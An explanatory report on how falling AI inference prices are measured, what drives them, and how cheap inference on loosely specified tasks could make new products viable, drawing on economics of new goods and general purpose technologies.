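# Cheap, fast AI inference as a source of new products, and how far it matters whether AI reasons like a person

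## What is AI inference, and what is a "fuzzy" task?

AI inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. It happens when a person asks a chatbot a question, or when a program sends a model a photograph of a receipt and gets back the total. Before that, a developer trains the model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it (its weights), using a very large body of text and other data, until the outputs are useful. The developer pays for training once per model, while inference costs something every time anyone uses it.

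Inference has become much cheaper and faster since 2023. Some programmers, bloggers and company heads think that, because of this change, AI will have its main economic effect by doing simple, loosely specified jobs millions of times over.

### Models, tokens and prices

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. A word averages about 1.5 tokens, according to jyn's *tokens too cheap to meter* (2026). The model takes a sequence of tokens and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge a fixed price per token the customer sends and a higher price per token the model produces.

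The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. As jyn points out, a small model can cost less per token than a large one but use more tokens on the same task, because it needs more intermediate steps or has to correct a first draft. Cost per task, the total charge for the tokens used to finish a piece of work, is closer to what a buyer cares about.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring method. The Intelligence Index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, is a widely used composite. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a post by Benjamin Dichter, describes it as a weighted average of nine tests, with 34% of the weight on multi-step "agentic" tasks, 24% on coding, 24% on scientific reasoning and 18% on general capability. Dichter finds the index a reasonably good indicator but notes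 that two models with the same score may have different strengths. About a third of the score also depends on carrying out long chains of actions, an ability that matters little to a firm that wants its mail sorted.

Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Small models have fewer weights and cost less to run. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights, so anyone can run them on their own machine or rent them from a hosting company. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens.

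Those extra tokens also take time. Latency is the delay between sending a request and receiving the answer. Engineers distinguish "serving", where requests arrive unpredictably and each user wants a quick response, from "offline" work, where the operator runs one big batch. A tool that corrects a sentence while someone types it needs low latency, while a company classifying last year's letters overnight can ignore latency almost entirely.

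### Tasks with no written rule

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer has written out in full. For example, the rule for adding a column of numbers is short and works for every column.

No short rule decides whether a letter is a complaint. A search for the word "complaint" would flag a customer who writes "I have no complaints" and miss one who sarcastically thanks the company for a third broken kettle. A programmer can keep adding rules, but new exceptions will keep appearing. Yet a clerk with a week's experience sorts such letters easily, and most colleagues would agree with most of the clerk's decisions.

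A fuzzy task has loosely structured input and no exact written rule for turning that input into the right output, but a person can still recognise a good answer. Fuzzy tasks can be easy, such as spotting that "St. Mary's Hosp., Rm 4" and "Saint Marys Hospital (room four)" are the same place. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person but isn't fuzzy. Some tasks are also fuzzier than others. People will mostly agree on whether a letter is a complaint, but twenty different replies to it might all be acceptable, and two managers could reasonably prefer different ones.

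The economist David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) gives the best-known account of why such work resisted automation. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. For example, anyone can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can explain how. Autor argued that programmers can write down only procedures that somebody understands well enough to state. Computers therefore took over work with explicit steps, such as bookkeeping, while people kept the work that calls for judgement, flexibility and common sense. Autor's examples range from writing a persuasive paragraph to cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl. Much of this work is not highly paid or highly regarded.

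Autor described two ways round the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as they do on an assembly line. Or they can use machine learning, in which a machine infers a rule from many examples, though Autor thought its results were uneven at the time. Email providers had already been filtering spam this way for years, but each filter needed its own labelled examples and someone to build it, so the method was worthwhile only for tasks that came up in great volume. A buyer can start using a general language model after describing the task in a paragraph of plain English.

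Part of the old difficulty remains. Whatever rule the model applies is in its weights, where the buyer cannot read it and compare it with the right one. Somebody or something therefore has to check the answers to find out whether they are good.

### One email, from input to output

Suppose a retailer receives this email: "Third time writing. You charged me twice for the kettle and I still don't have one that works. I fly out Friday." The retailer's program gives the model the same instructions for every email. The model must choose one category from a list (billing, delivery, faulty goods, other), give an urgency score from 1 to 5, and draft a reply of under eighty words that promises no refund. It must return the three results as labelled fields that another program can process.

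The program joins the instruction to the email and sends both to the model, perhaps 600 tokens in total. The model produces about 150 tokens: the category "billing", an urgency of 5, and a short reply that apologises, mentions the double charge and promises a call before Friday. Ordinary code then checks that the category is on the list and that the score is a number, moves the message to the top of the billing queue, and shows the draft to a member of staff.

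The instruction included no explanation that "I fly out Friday" means there is a deadline. The category is debatable, though, because the customer has both a faulty kettle and a double charge, and a different clerk might have filed the message elsewhere.

At illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.0006 and the output $0.00075, so one email costs about an eighth of a cent and a million emails cost $1,350. A reasoning model at the same prices that first wrote 1,000 tokens of intermediate steps would add half a cent per email, making the job nearly five times as expensive. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a misfiled email costs the retailer.

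Matt Webb, a British technologist and blogger, described a real case of the same pattern in February 2023. Webb wanted a better way to browse *In Our Time*, a BBC radio discussion programme with almost 1,000 episodes. The BBC had a web page for each episode, but the novelist Sloan (2023) remarked in *Phase change* that there was no structured data and nothing to connect episodes that shared a feature. The pages were easy to collect, but they set out the guests, their universities and the reading lists in many different ways. Webb expected to spend a few days writing fiddly code to extract this information.

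Webb instead gave that step to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Writing the connection took 20 minutes, and the program ran overnight and cost $30, or about three cents a page. Webb specified the output format and set the model's "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, to zero. The output sometimes broke the format, so Webb wrote a little code to repair it. Webb then asked for a Dewey decimal number, the code libraries use to shelve books by subject, and got classifications that were imperfect but good enough to browse by. Webb gave no error rate, and a misfiled episode does little harm on a hobby site, so the case is better evidence of the time and money needed to set up a fuzzy task than of accuracy.

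Webb had thought of language models as smart autocomplete, but had now used one as a "function call", meaning a step inside a program, and as a "universal coupling" between messy material and software that needs tidy material.

### What people claim will follow

Writers on cheap, fast inference often claim that it will create new products, that this matters more than whether models match human reasoning, and that robots could extend the effect to physical work. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

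Webb made early, ambitious claims about new products, comparing the shift to the arrival of the web in the mid-1990s. In October 2023 Webb published a short post titled "Intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase comes from a 1954 speech by Lewis Strauss, then head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who promised that electricity would be too cheap to meter. Household electricity is still metered. By 2026 the phrase had become a stock slogan, and *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) attributes it to the leader of OpenAI.

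The essayist Venkatesh Rao (2023), in *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, built on Webb's post with an example. Rao owned boxes of cheap electronic parts with almost no documentation, and for a couple of years had not bothered to look up what they were. ChatGPT turned a photograph of a packing list into usable notes. Rao reasoned that it makes no sense to spend $30 worth of effort learning about a 50-cent part, but it does make sense to spend 25 cents. ChatGPT did not replace a worker, because the task had been too dull and too low in value for anyone to do. However, Rao suspected that the query had cost OpenAI more in computing than the parts were worth. If so, the low price that made the task worthwhile was partly a subsidy.

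Others expect the effect to spread through products that people already own. In *An AI Haunted World*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick reports running a fairly complex model on a phone and predicts that a surprising number of products will soon have "intelligence of a sort". Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells AI, wrote in 2025 that lower prices "lead to much more use" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). A more concrete example is Dichter's CatalystNeuro project to check about ten thousand scientific papers for reuse of shared data, which cheaper models made affordable.

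In *Where AI Provides Value*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier gives sharpening blurred images as an example of a task where AI's speed is useful. People do this well, but far too slowly to keep up with video. AI does not necessarily become faster as it gets cheaper. In *When LLM prices fall 10x every year*, Anand lists tools that would become practical if models were 100 times cheaper, but flags as "an important assumption" that they would also be 100 times faster.

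The claim that human-level reasoning matters less dates from about the time ChatGPT became successful. In January 2023 the marketing writer Seth Godin wrote in *The coming ubiquity* that AI's impact would come from its being "widespread, cheap and always there", rather than from regularly beating the best human effort. A few months later Willison (2023) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who observed that novelists who imagine a runaway superintelligence had overlooked what would almost surely come first, a world of machines "0.01% intelligent" that millions of people could use at practically no cost. Rao went further, objecting that people judge intelligence by peak performances, such as a chess championship or an entrance exam, when most useful thinking is patient attention to tedious detail, which a machine can keep up indefinitely.

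In *The 3 AI Use Cases*, Drew Breunig (2024) turned this into a classification that other developers adopted. "Gods" are autonomous systems that replace people. "Interns" are assistants that work under an expert, who catches their mistakes. "Cogs" do one task, unsupervised, inside a larger piece of software, and builders usually make them from small open models. The retailer's email sorter is a cog as long as nobody has to read its drafts. Willison (2024) described cogs as components reliable enough that nobody needs to review everything they do, and gave speech transcription as an example.

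Breunig's post only partly supports the claim. It describes cogs as by far the dominant use among business teams building with AI, but credits interns with the "lion's share" of the value so far. Breunig also says cogs have a low tolerance for error because no expert is watching, so a cheap model that is right nine times in ten may not be accurate enough. The top category is also no longer hypothetical. Willison called it "effectively science fiction" in October 2024, but by August 2026 CatalystNeuro could mention models that fix bugs spanning a whole codebase and make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. Dichter, who argues that cheap models are important, admits to having chosen models for agentic coding almost entirely on capability.

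The claim about robots has had fewer early advocates, and they have meant different things by it. In *Trusted and Trustworthy AI*, Schneier (2023) imagined factories where AI systems schedule conventional robots, order supplies, arrange shipping, and call in people for repairs or for jobs too specialised for the machines. A more ambitious version has the model control the robots' movements, so that a machine could carry out a loosely worded instruction in a room it has never encountered. That would make it possible to automate Autor's example of breaking an egg, as well as his example of writing a persuasive paragraph.

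## How fast is inference getting cheaper, and by which measure?

Published estimates of how fast inference is getting cheaper range from 7% to 13-fold a year, with a few far higher. Over much of the same period, the cost of using the best available model has risen. The studies use different data, but much of the gap comes from what each researcher chose to compare. For example, one model's price can stay the same for a year while the lowest price for matching its test score falls to a tenth of what it was.

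### One market, several rates

In this example with made-up numbers, only one model, A, is on sale in January. By the following January, A's price has fallen slightly and two competitors, B and C, have gone on sale. B is a small model that matches A's test score, and C is a reasoning model that beats it. For each model, input and output tokens are priced the same.

| Model | Test score | Price per million tokens, first January | Price per million tokens, second January | Tokens per task | Cost per task, second January |
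|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 | $9 | 20,000 | $0.18 |
| B | 60 | not on sale | $1 | 15,000 | $0.015 |
| C | 80 | not on sale | $20 | 50,000 | $1.00 |

A task on A cost $0.20 in the first January. A researcher could report any of these rates:

| Measure | First January | Second January | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own price per million tokens | $10 | $9 | 10% fall |
| Average price of the models on sale | $10 | $10 | none |
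| Typical price of a model that scores 60 | $10 | $3 | 70% fall |
| Lowest price per million tokens for a score of 60 | $10 | $1 | 10-fold fall |
| Lowest cost per task for a score of 60 | $0.20 | $0.015 | 13-fold fall |
| Cost per task of the best model | $0.20 | $1.00 | 5-fold rise |

The $3 is an average of $9 and $1, the prices of the two models that score 60 in the second January. Economists usually average the logarithms of prices, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out, and here that gives the square root of 9 × 1, or $3. A regression of log price on score and date, using the four prices in the first table, gives the same answer.

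B also uses fewer tokens than A, so the cost per task falls further than the price per token. If B had been a reasoning model that used 200,000 tokens per task, each task would have cost $0.20, which is more than a task costs with A, despite B's much lower price per token.

All six rows describe the market correctly. A customer who never switches saves 10%, and one who moves to B saves more than 90%.

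### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The fastest published price declines come from studies that fix a test score and find the cheapest model that reaches it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this measure "expenditure at fixed score". It has no finite value for a model that cannot reach the score, so a price series for a given score can begin only once a model reaches it.

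In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a study, described in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of what it was, a 13-fold fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) dates this rate from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to late 2021.

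Their main example uses GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, released on 31 January 2025, scored 75% at an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. This 725-fold drop is equivalent to roughly 80-fold a year, about six times the average rate.

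It does fit the study's finding that the cost of a given performance level falls more slowly over time. The cost falls by about 66% a quarter when the level is new, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

The rates also vary by subject. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. Costs also sometimes fall unevenly over time. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

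In 2025 Epoch AI published a much wider range of price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the performance milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The analysis used prices per token, so it didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

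### What made it cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at 5- to 10-fold a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They took the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would not choose it. To the rest they fitted this equation:

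log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 95% to 97% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 52%. The key number is β₂, the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score.

The equation gives a 5.3-fold annual fall in cost on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and an 11.7-fold fall on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, but it is based on only 13 data points, and the interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. When Gundlach and colleagues put the dominated models back in, the estimates dropped to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold respectively.

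Gundlach and colleagues then tried to divide the fall in price between hardware, algorithms and shrinking profit margins. For hardware, they borrowed an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year, which makes inference about 1.4 times cheaper each year. To separate technical progress from shrinking margins, they looked at open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the machines. Open-weight models became about 4.6 times cheaper a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 times cheaper on the mathematics problems. Dividing by 1.4 leaves a factor of a little over 3, which they attribute to algorithms, including better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

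The remainder is the gap between open-weight models and the rest, which they attribute to competition. The size of this gap is uncertain, since their figures imply a factor of about 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics problems.

The factor for algorithms is also less certain than it looks, because it is what remains after the other factors are removed, and it depends on the decision to drop dominated models. Among all open-weight models, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold a year, and the uncertainty interval includes a rise. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses a different method and also attributes nearly all of the decline to software and model design.

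Gundlach and colleagues found, as Epoch AI did, that prices fall much faster at high levels of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year in their top band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. The slower rates are more relevant to the argument that cheap models will do simple jobs in bulk. A retailer sorting email, for example, probably does not need a score that no model could reach last year. If its task resembles the lower bands or the older performance levels, its costs have been falling perhaps 2- to 5-fold a year, from an already low level. The 13-fold rate is a better guide for tasks that have only just become possible. However, all these benchmarks consist of problems with definite answers, and nobody has a comparable price series for work with letters or receipts.

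### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best-scoring model at each date, regardless of cost. The cost of running that model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

Inference can get cheaper while record scores get more expensive to reach. If the price of a given amount of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, reaching the record costs 10 times as much. Developers have been using more inference to get higher scores, through bigger models and longer chains of reasoning. This accounts for a large part of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost the same to run, scores improved about half as fast as when cost was ignored.

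Epoch AI argued in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord that buyers pay for inference every time they use it, but the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so a high cost may not last long. A firm that needs one fixed capability can wait a year and pay much less, while one that always wants the newest model will pay more per task over time. An average across both kinds of buyer may show little change.

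### Price indices

Government statisticians have to follow a whole market, including the models that are poor value. They usually use a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price a month earlier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in its consumer price index. A new product enters the comparison only in its second month on sale, so the index leaves out any improvement that arrives with the product. In the made-up market, the index would include A's 10% price change but leave out the arrival of B.

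*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and combines thousands of benchmark scores into a single capability score for each model that had them. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 7% a year on a matched-model index, which tracks the same models over time. It fell about 40% a year on a quality-adjusted (hedonic) index, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

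The quality-adjusted index comes from a regression of log price on capability and month. Its movement over any period breaks down as follows:

change in index = change in average log price − (β × change in average capability)

Here β is how much more buyers pay, in log price, for one extra unit of capability. Over Zhu's period, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year. The models on sale also became more capable, and valued at β, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. Adjusted for capability, the log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year. The whole decline comes from better models, since posted prices rose slightly.

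The result depends on how accurately benchmarks measure capability. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones in Zhu's scale. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that developers had trained on the questions, and six showed such signs. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated rate of price decline, because the index depends on the gaps between models as well as their order. Across the different treatments, the estimated price decline ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 a year in logs, or about 29% to 59%. The main figure in an earlier version of the paper was 0.73, but Zhu traced part of that to a change of data source in August 2026 and now ends the period in July.

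The decline also came in steps, as new models arrived. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano contributed most. From January to July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that quality-adjusted prices fell faster, by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. They used weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. Their index holds capability, speed and several other features constant, and gives more weight to models that sell more tokens. The weighting probably explains some of the difference from Zhu's figure, since the decline also became steeper when Zhu weighted a small subset of models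 by use. Zhang, Zhang and Xu also cover a longer period, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models.

Zhang and colleagues found that prices for matched models fell 14% a year, but rose about 11% a year when weighted by tokens. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had launched at promotional prices that later rose. The average price customers paid per token fell 17% a year. This is slower than the quality-adjusted rate because customers took much of the benefit as better models instead of lower bills.

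Some published figures use posted prices with no adjustment for quality. Du sorted 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into tiers and estimated that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for flagships. The fitted trends explain only 19% of the price variation in the economy tier and 31% in the mid-range tier. The flagship result also partly reflects Du's definition of a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, which excludes any model once its price falls to $5 or less.

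### From tokens to finished tasks

Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the cost of running eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including competition mathematics and code generation. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price per token cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks. On the same question, one model might use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another, and repeated runs of one model could differ almost tenfold.

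Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues both allow for this by multiplying prices by the tokens each model used. Zhu tried to build a quality-adjusted index per task and could not establish a decline. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year in logs, with an interval from −0.61 to 1.45. A 13-fold fall would be about −2.6 on that scale, far outside the interval, so Zhu's result appears to contradict Epoch AI's.

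Zhu says the data cannot support that reading. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and 87 models were on its cost frontier over the months in question. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of them. Because most of the cheapest options are missing, the data cannot show how fast the lowest price fell. The token counts also come from a single round of measurement in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in every earlier month.

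The flat index for early 2026 seems harder to reconcile with Benjamin Dichter's calculation for CatalystNeuro. Dichter found that the cost per task of reaching one level of the Intelligence Index fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. But Dichter followed the cheapest model at that level, while Zhu's index averages over hundreds of models, including many that a buyer looking for a low price wouldn't choose. Timing may also matter, because GPT-5.6 Luna came out around July 2026, at the end of Zhu's period, and a new model can take a month to appear in Zhu's data.

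Dichter's measure is more useful for deciding whether a large job is affordable, provided the cheap model is good enough at that job. In Dichter's project, a pass over about ten thousand papers cost a little over $100 in August and would have cost several thousand dollars in March. None of these measures includes the cost of checking the answers.

### Do prices reflect costs?

A price can fall because the product is cheaper to make or because the seller accepts a smaller margin. Rao suspected in 2023 that OpenAI was covering part of the cost of a query, and the same doubt applies to the price estimates. Nils Lehr, in a comment under Roodman and Bye's post, suggested that the curve would be much flatter if it accounted for AI companies' losses.

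That would be true only if the subsidy had grown. If sellers had always charged half of what inference cost them, price and cost would have fallen at the same rate. A growing subsidy also becomes large quickly. If costs fell 5-fold a year while prices fell 13-fold, sellers who started by charging the full cost would charge 38% of it after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. Subsidies could explain a sharp drop over a few months, but they are unlikely to account for most of a decline that has lasted since 2023.

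Prices for open-weight models help show whether falling prices reflect falling costs. A company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss for long, since customers can move to another host offering the same model. Gundlach and colleagues still found that prices fell more than 4-fold a year among the best-value open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit at that price, which Du does not show.

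List prices also differ from what customers pay. Large customers negotiate discounts, and sellers charge less for work that can wait or for text that the model has recently processed. Zhu could not observe these discounts. The prices customers paid fell faster than the index shows if discounts grew, and slower if they shrank.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in 2026 the price of inference per token plunged while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, rose. Phillips attributes the plunge to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes the industry's cost structure as increasingly "underwater".

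The cost of a token can fall even while chip rents rise, because it also depends on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. If rent goes from $2 to $3 an hour while better software triples the output, each token costs half as much as before. The 3-fold annual gain from algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues estimate would be enough to do this, if it continued into 2026. They also assume that computing hardware gets cheaper each year, but rising rents mean that hardware may recently have been pushing token costs up instead.

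Company accounts could settle whether inference is underpriced if they separated the computing used to answer customers from the computing used to develop new models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, but that total does not separate the two uses. A company can lose money overall while earning a profit on every token it sells, so losses alone are weak evidence that inference is underpriced.

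More practically, a business that builds a product on cheap inference has to worry that its supplier will raise the price. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash both became more expensive after customers had adopted them. An open-weight model gives some protection because the business can change hosts or run the model itself, but it would still pay the going rate for GPUs.

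## How could cheaper and faster inference make new products possible?

A low price for inference is only one of the things a new product needs. A company has reason to build a product when it expects to earn enough from each use to cover the one-off cost of building it. Suppose customers use the product N times, each use brings in v, serving each use costs c, and the company pays a fixed cost F however many uses there are. The product is worth building if:

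N × (v − c) > F

The value v can come from fees, advertising or savings elsewhere in the business. The cost c covers inference and any checking of the output. The fixed cost F covers work such as writing the software, connecting it to customers' systems and finding customers. Cheaper inference lowers c, but whether that is enough depends on the other three numbers.

### A million captions

Suppose an archive would pay a company $0.002 per caption to caption a million old photographs, or $2,000 in total. If each caption costs $0.30 to produce, the job costs $300,000. If each costs $0.0004, the job costs $400 and leaves $1,600, so the service is viable if its fixed costs are less than that. The $0.30 and $0.0004 figures are the GPQA Diamond costs of o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

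Most of that fall in price makes no difference to the company. If the price dropped 100-fold, from $0.30 to $0.003, the company would still lose money on every caption, and a bigger archive would add to the loss. The service becomes possible when the cost drops below $0.002. Once it reaches $0.0004, even free inference would add only another $400. A price cut matters most for tasks whose value lies between the old price and the new one. Once the price is well below a task's value, extra volume or a cheaper setup helps more than another price cut. With 100 million photographs, the same margin per caption would cover a fixed cost of $160,000.

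Appenzeller (2024) wrote *Welcome to LLMflation* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The article argued that every tenfold cut in cost opens up uses that were not commercially viable before. For example, for about $2, a model of GPT-3's class could process a year of speech from someone who talked for ten hours a day. The $2 covers only inference. A searchable diary of everything a person says would also need a recorder, good transcription, secure storage and the consent of the other people recorded, and it would have to be useful enough that people would pay for it.

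Cheaper inference may also reduce what a company can charge, because its rivals' costs fall too. If anyone can caption a photograph for $0.0004, competitors may offer the archive a price not far above that. The archive then gets most of the benefit, and a company that expects this may not build the service.

### What buyers gain from a new product

Romer (1994) showed in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions* that a modest change in cost can affect welfare much more than economists usually expect if it determines which products exist. In a standard model with a fixed set of goods, the loss from a tariff, as a fraction of national income, is roughly the square of the tariff rate, so a 10% tariff costs about 1% of national income. If the tariff can also keep new goods out of the country, the loss can be as much as twice the tariff rate, or 20% of national income.

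The difference depends on which buyers go without. When a tariff makes an existing product slightly more expensive, the buyers who give it up are those who barely thought it worth the old price, so they lose little. But if a product never reaches the market, everyone who would have bought it loses out, including people who would have paid several times the price. A small cut in profit per sale can keep a seller out if it has to pay a fixed cost to enter the market.

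High inference costs can keep products off the market in the same way. The 20% figure is an upper limit from a theoretical model, though, and doesn't measure how many products inference costs have blocked. In the same model, an unexpected tariff does less harm than an expected one, because sellers have already paid to bring their goods in. Likewise, a price cut that companies expect to last should lead to more new products than a launch promotion. Romer also asked why economists had paid so little attention to new goods. He suggested that the mathematics is difficult and that people resist the idea that the world they know came about through a long series of chance events.

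Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated the gain from a new breakfast cereal, Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. Before the launch nobody could buy it, which has the same effect as a price so high that nobody would buy it. Economists call the lowest such price the virtual price. To find it, Hausman estimated how sales varied with price and extended the demand curve to the price at which sales would be zero. The virtual price was about twice the actual price, so for consumers the launch was like a 50% price cut.

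Hausman calculated that the official price index for cereal could be about 25% too high because it ignored gains of this kind. A company that adds a brand can also raise the prices of its older brands, since some of the customers who leave them will switch to the new one. Allowing for this reduced the figure to 20%. Timothy Bresnahan, an editor of the volume containing the study, disputed the result. The method relies on guessing demand at prices no shop has charged, and on assumptions about why cereal prices in different cities moved together.

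Virtual prices also help to avoid overestimating the gain from cheap inference. The archive's virtual price is $0.002 per caption, so on a million captions the archive and the company together gain at most $1,600, less the fixed cost. The fall in cost per caption would suggest a saving of $299,600, but the archive would never have paid $0.30 per caption.

### The price of light

Lighting is the best-known case of a service that became vastly cheaper. In a history of lighting published in the same volume as Hausman's study, the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of a lumen-hour of light instead of the prices of candles, oil and electricity. In 1800, a person using tallow candles had to work for more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 100-watt bulb gives in 40 minutes. By 1992, the same amount of light from a compact fluorescent bulb took less than half a second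 of work. Conventional price indices didn't reflect nearly all of this fall because they tracked the prices of fuels and lamps, not the amount of light people got from them.

This closely resembles the difference between one AI model's price and the lowest price for a given test score. Cheap light also made new uses possible, such as floodlit sports grounds, which candles could not have lit at any realistic price. But unlike the light from dim lamps, which can add up to enough for a room, poor translations of a contract do not add up to a good one, so cheap answers below some level of quality may have no value.

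Inference is also harder to judge than electric light, since anyone can see whether a lamp is on. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) calls inference a "credence good", meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even after they receive it. Early electricity companies charged per lamp per month. From about 1889, meters let companies and customers measure the energy delivered, and per-lamp pricing disappeared within a decade. No comparable meter exists for the quality of an answer.

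Sarantinos argues that cautious buyers therefore send even trivial jobs to the most expensive model, conclude that AI is expensive, and abandon projects that would have worked with a cheaper one. If so, some products fail the entry condition only because the buyer is using the wrong value of c. Sarantinos does not count these projects, and works for Veltisto, a company with a commercial interest in the grading and trading of inference that the paper proposes.

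### Inventions that have to come with it

Cheap electric light also needed power stations, wiring and sockets. Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built a theory around this kind of dependence in their 1995 paper on "general purpose technologies". These technologies are useful in many industries, keep improving, and give the industries that use them more reason to invent things of their own. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors are standard examples. The users' inventions are called complementary because they and the underlying technology make each other more valuable.

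The theory predicts that companies developing the core technology and users inventing applications for it will both invest too little and too late. A company that improves the technology collects only part of the benefit, since much of it goes to users. A user who invents an application makes the technology more valuable. This benefits the supplier and, through further improvements, other users, but the inventor earns nothing from those benefits. Each side also has reason to wait for the other. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The larger gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

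jyn expects language models to become part of every area of computing within a year or two, with quality and access, not the number of tokens, limiting their use. Software companies can certainly add a model to a program faster than factories could rewire. But the theory gives reasons to expect a longer delay wherever customers have to reorganise their work, since thousands of separate businesses must each work out what to change.

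In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied similar reasoning to machine learning. They treat it as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as using available information to fill in missing information. Software that decides whether a letter is a complaint is, in this sense, predicting what a competent clerk would say. As prediction gets cheaper, people use it for tasks they used to do without it. Human prediction loses value, while the things used alongside prediction become more valuable, including data, the ability to act on a result, and judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters.

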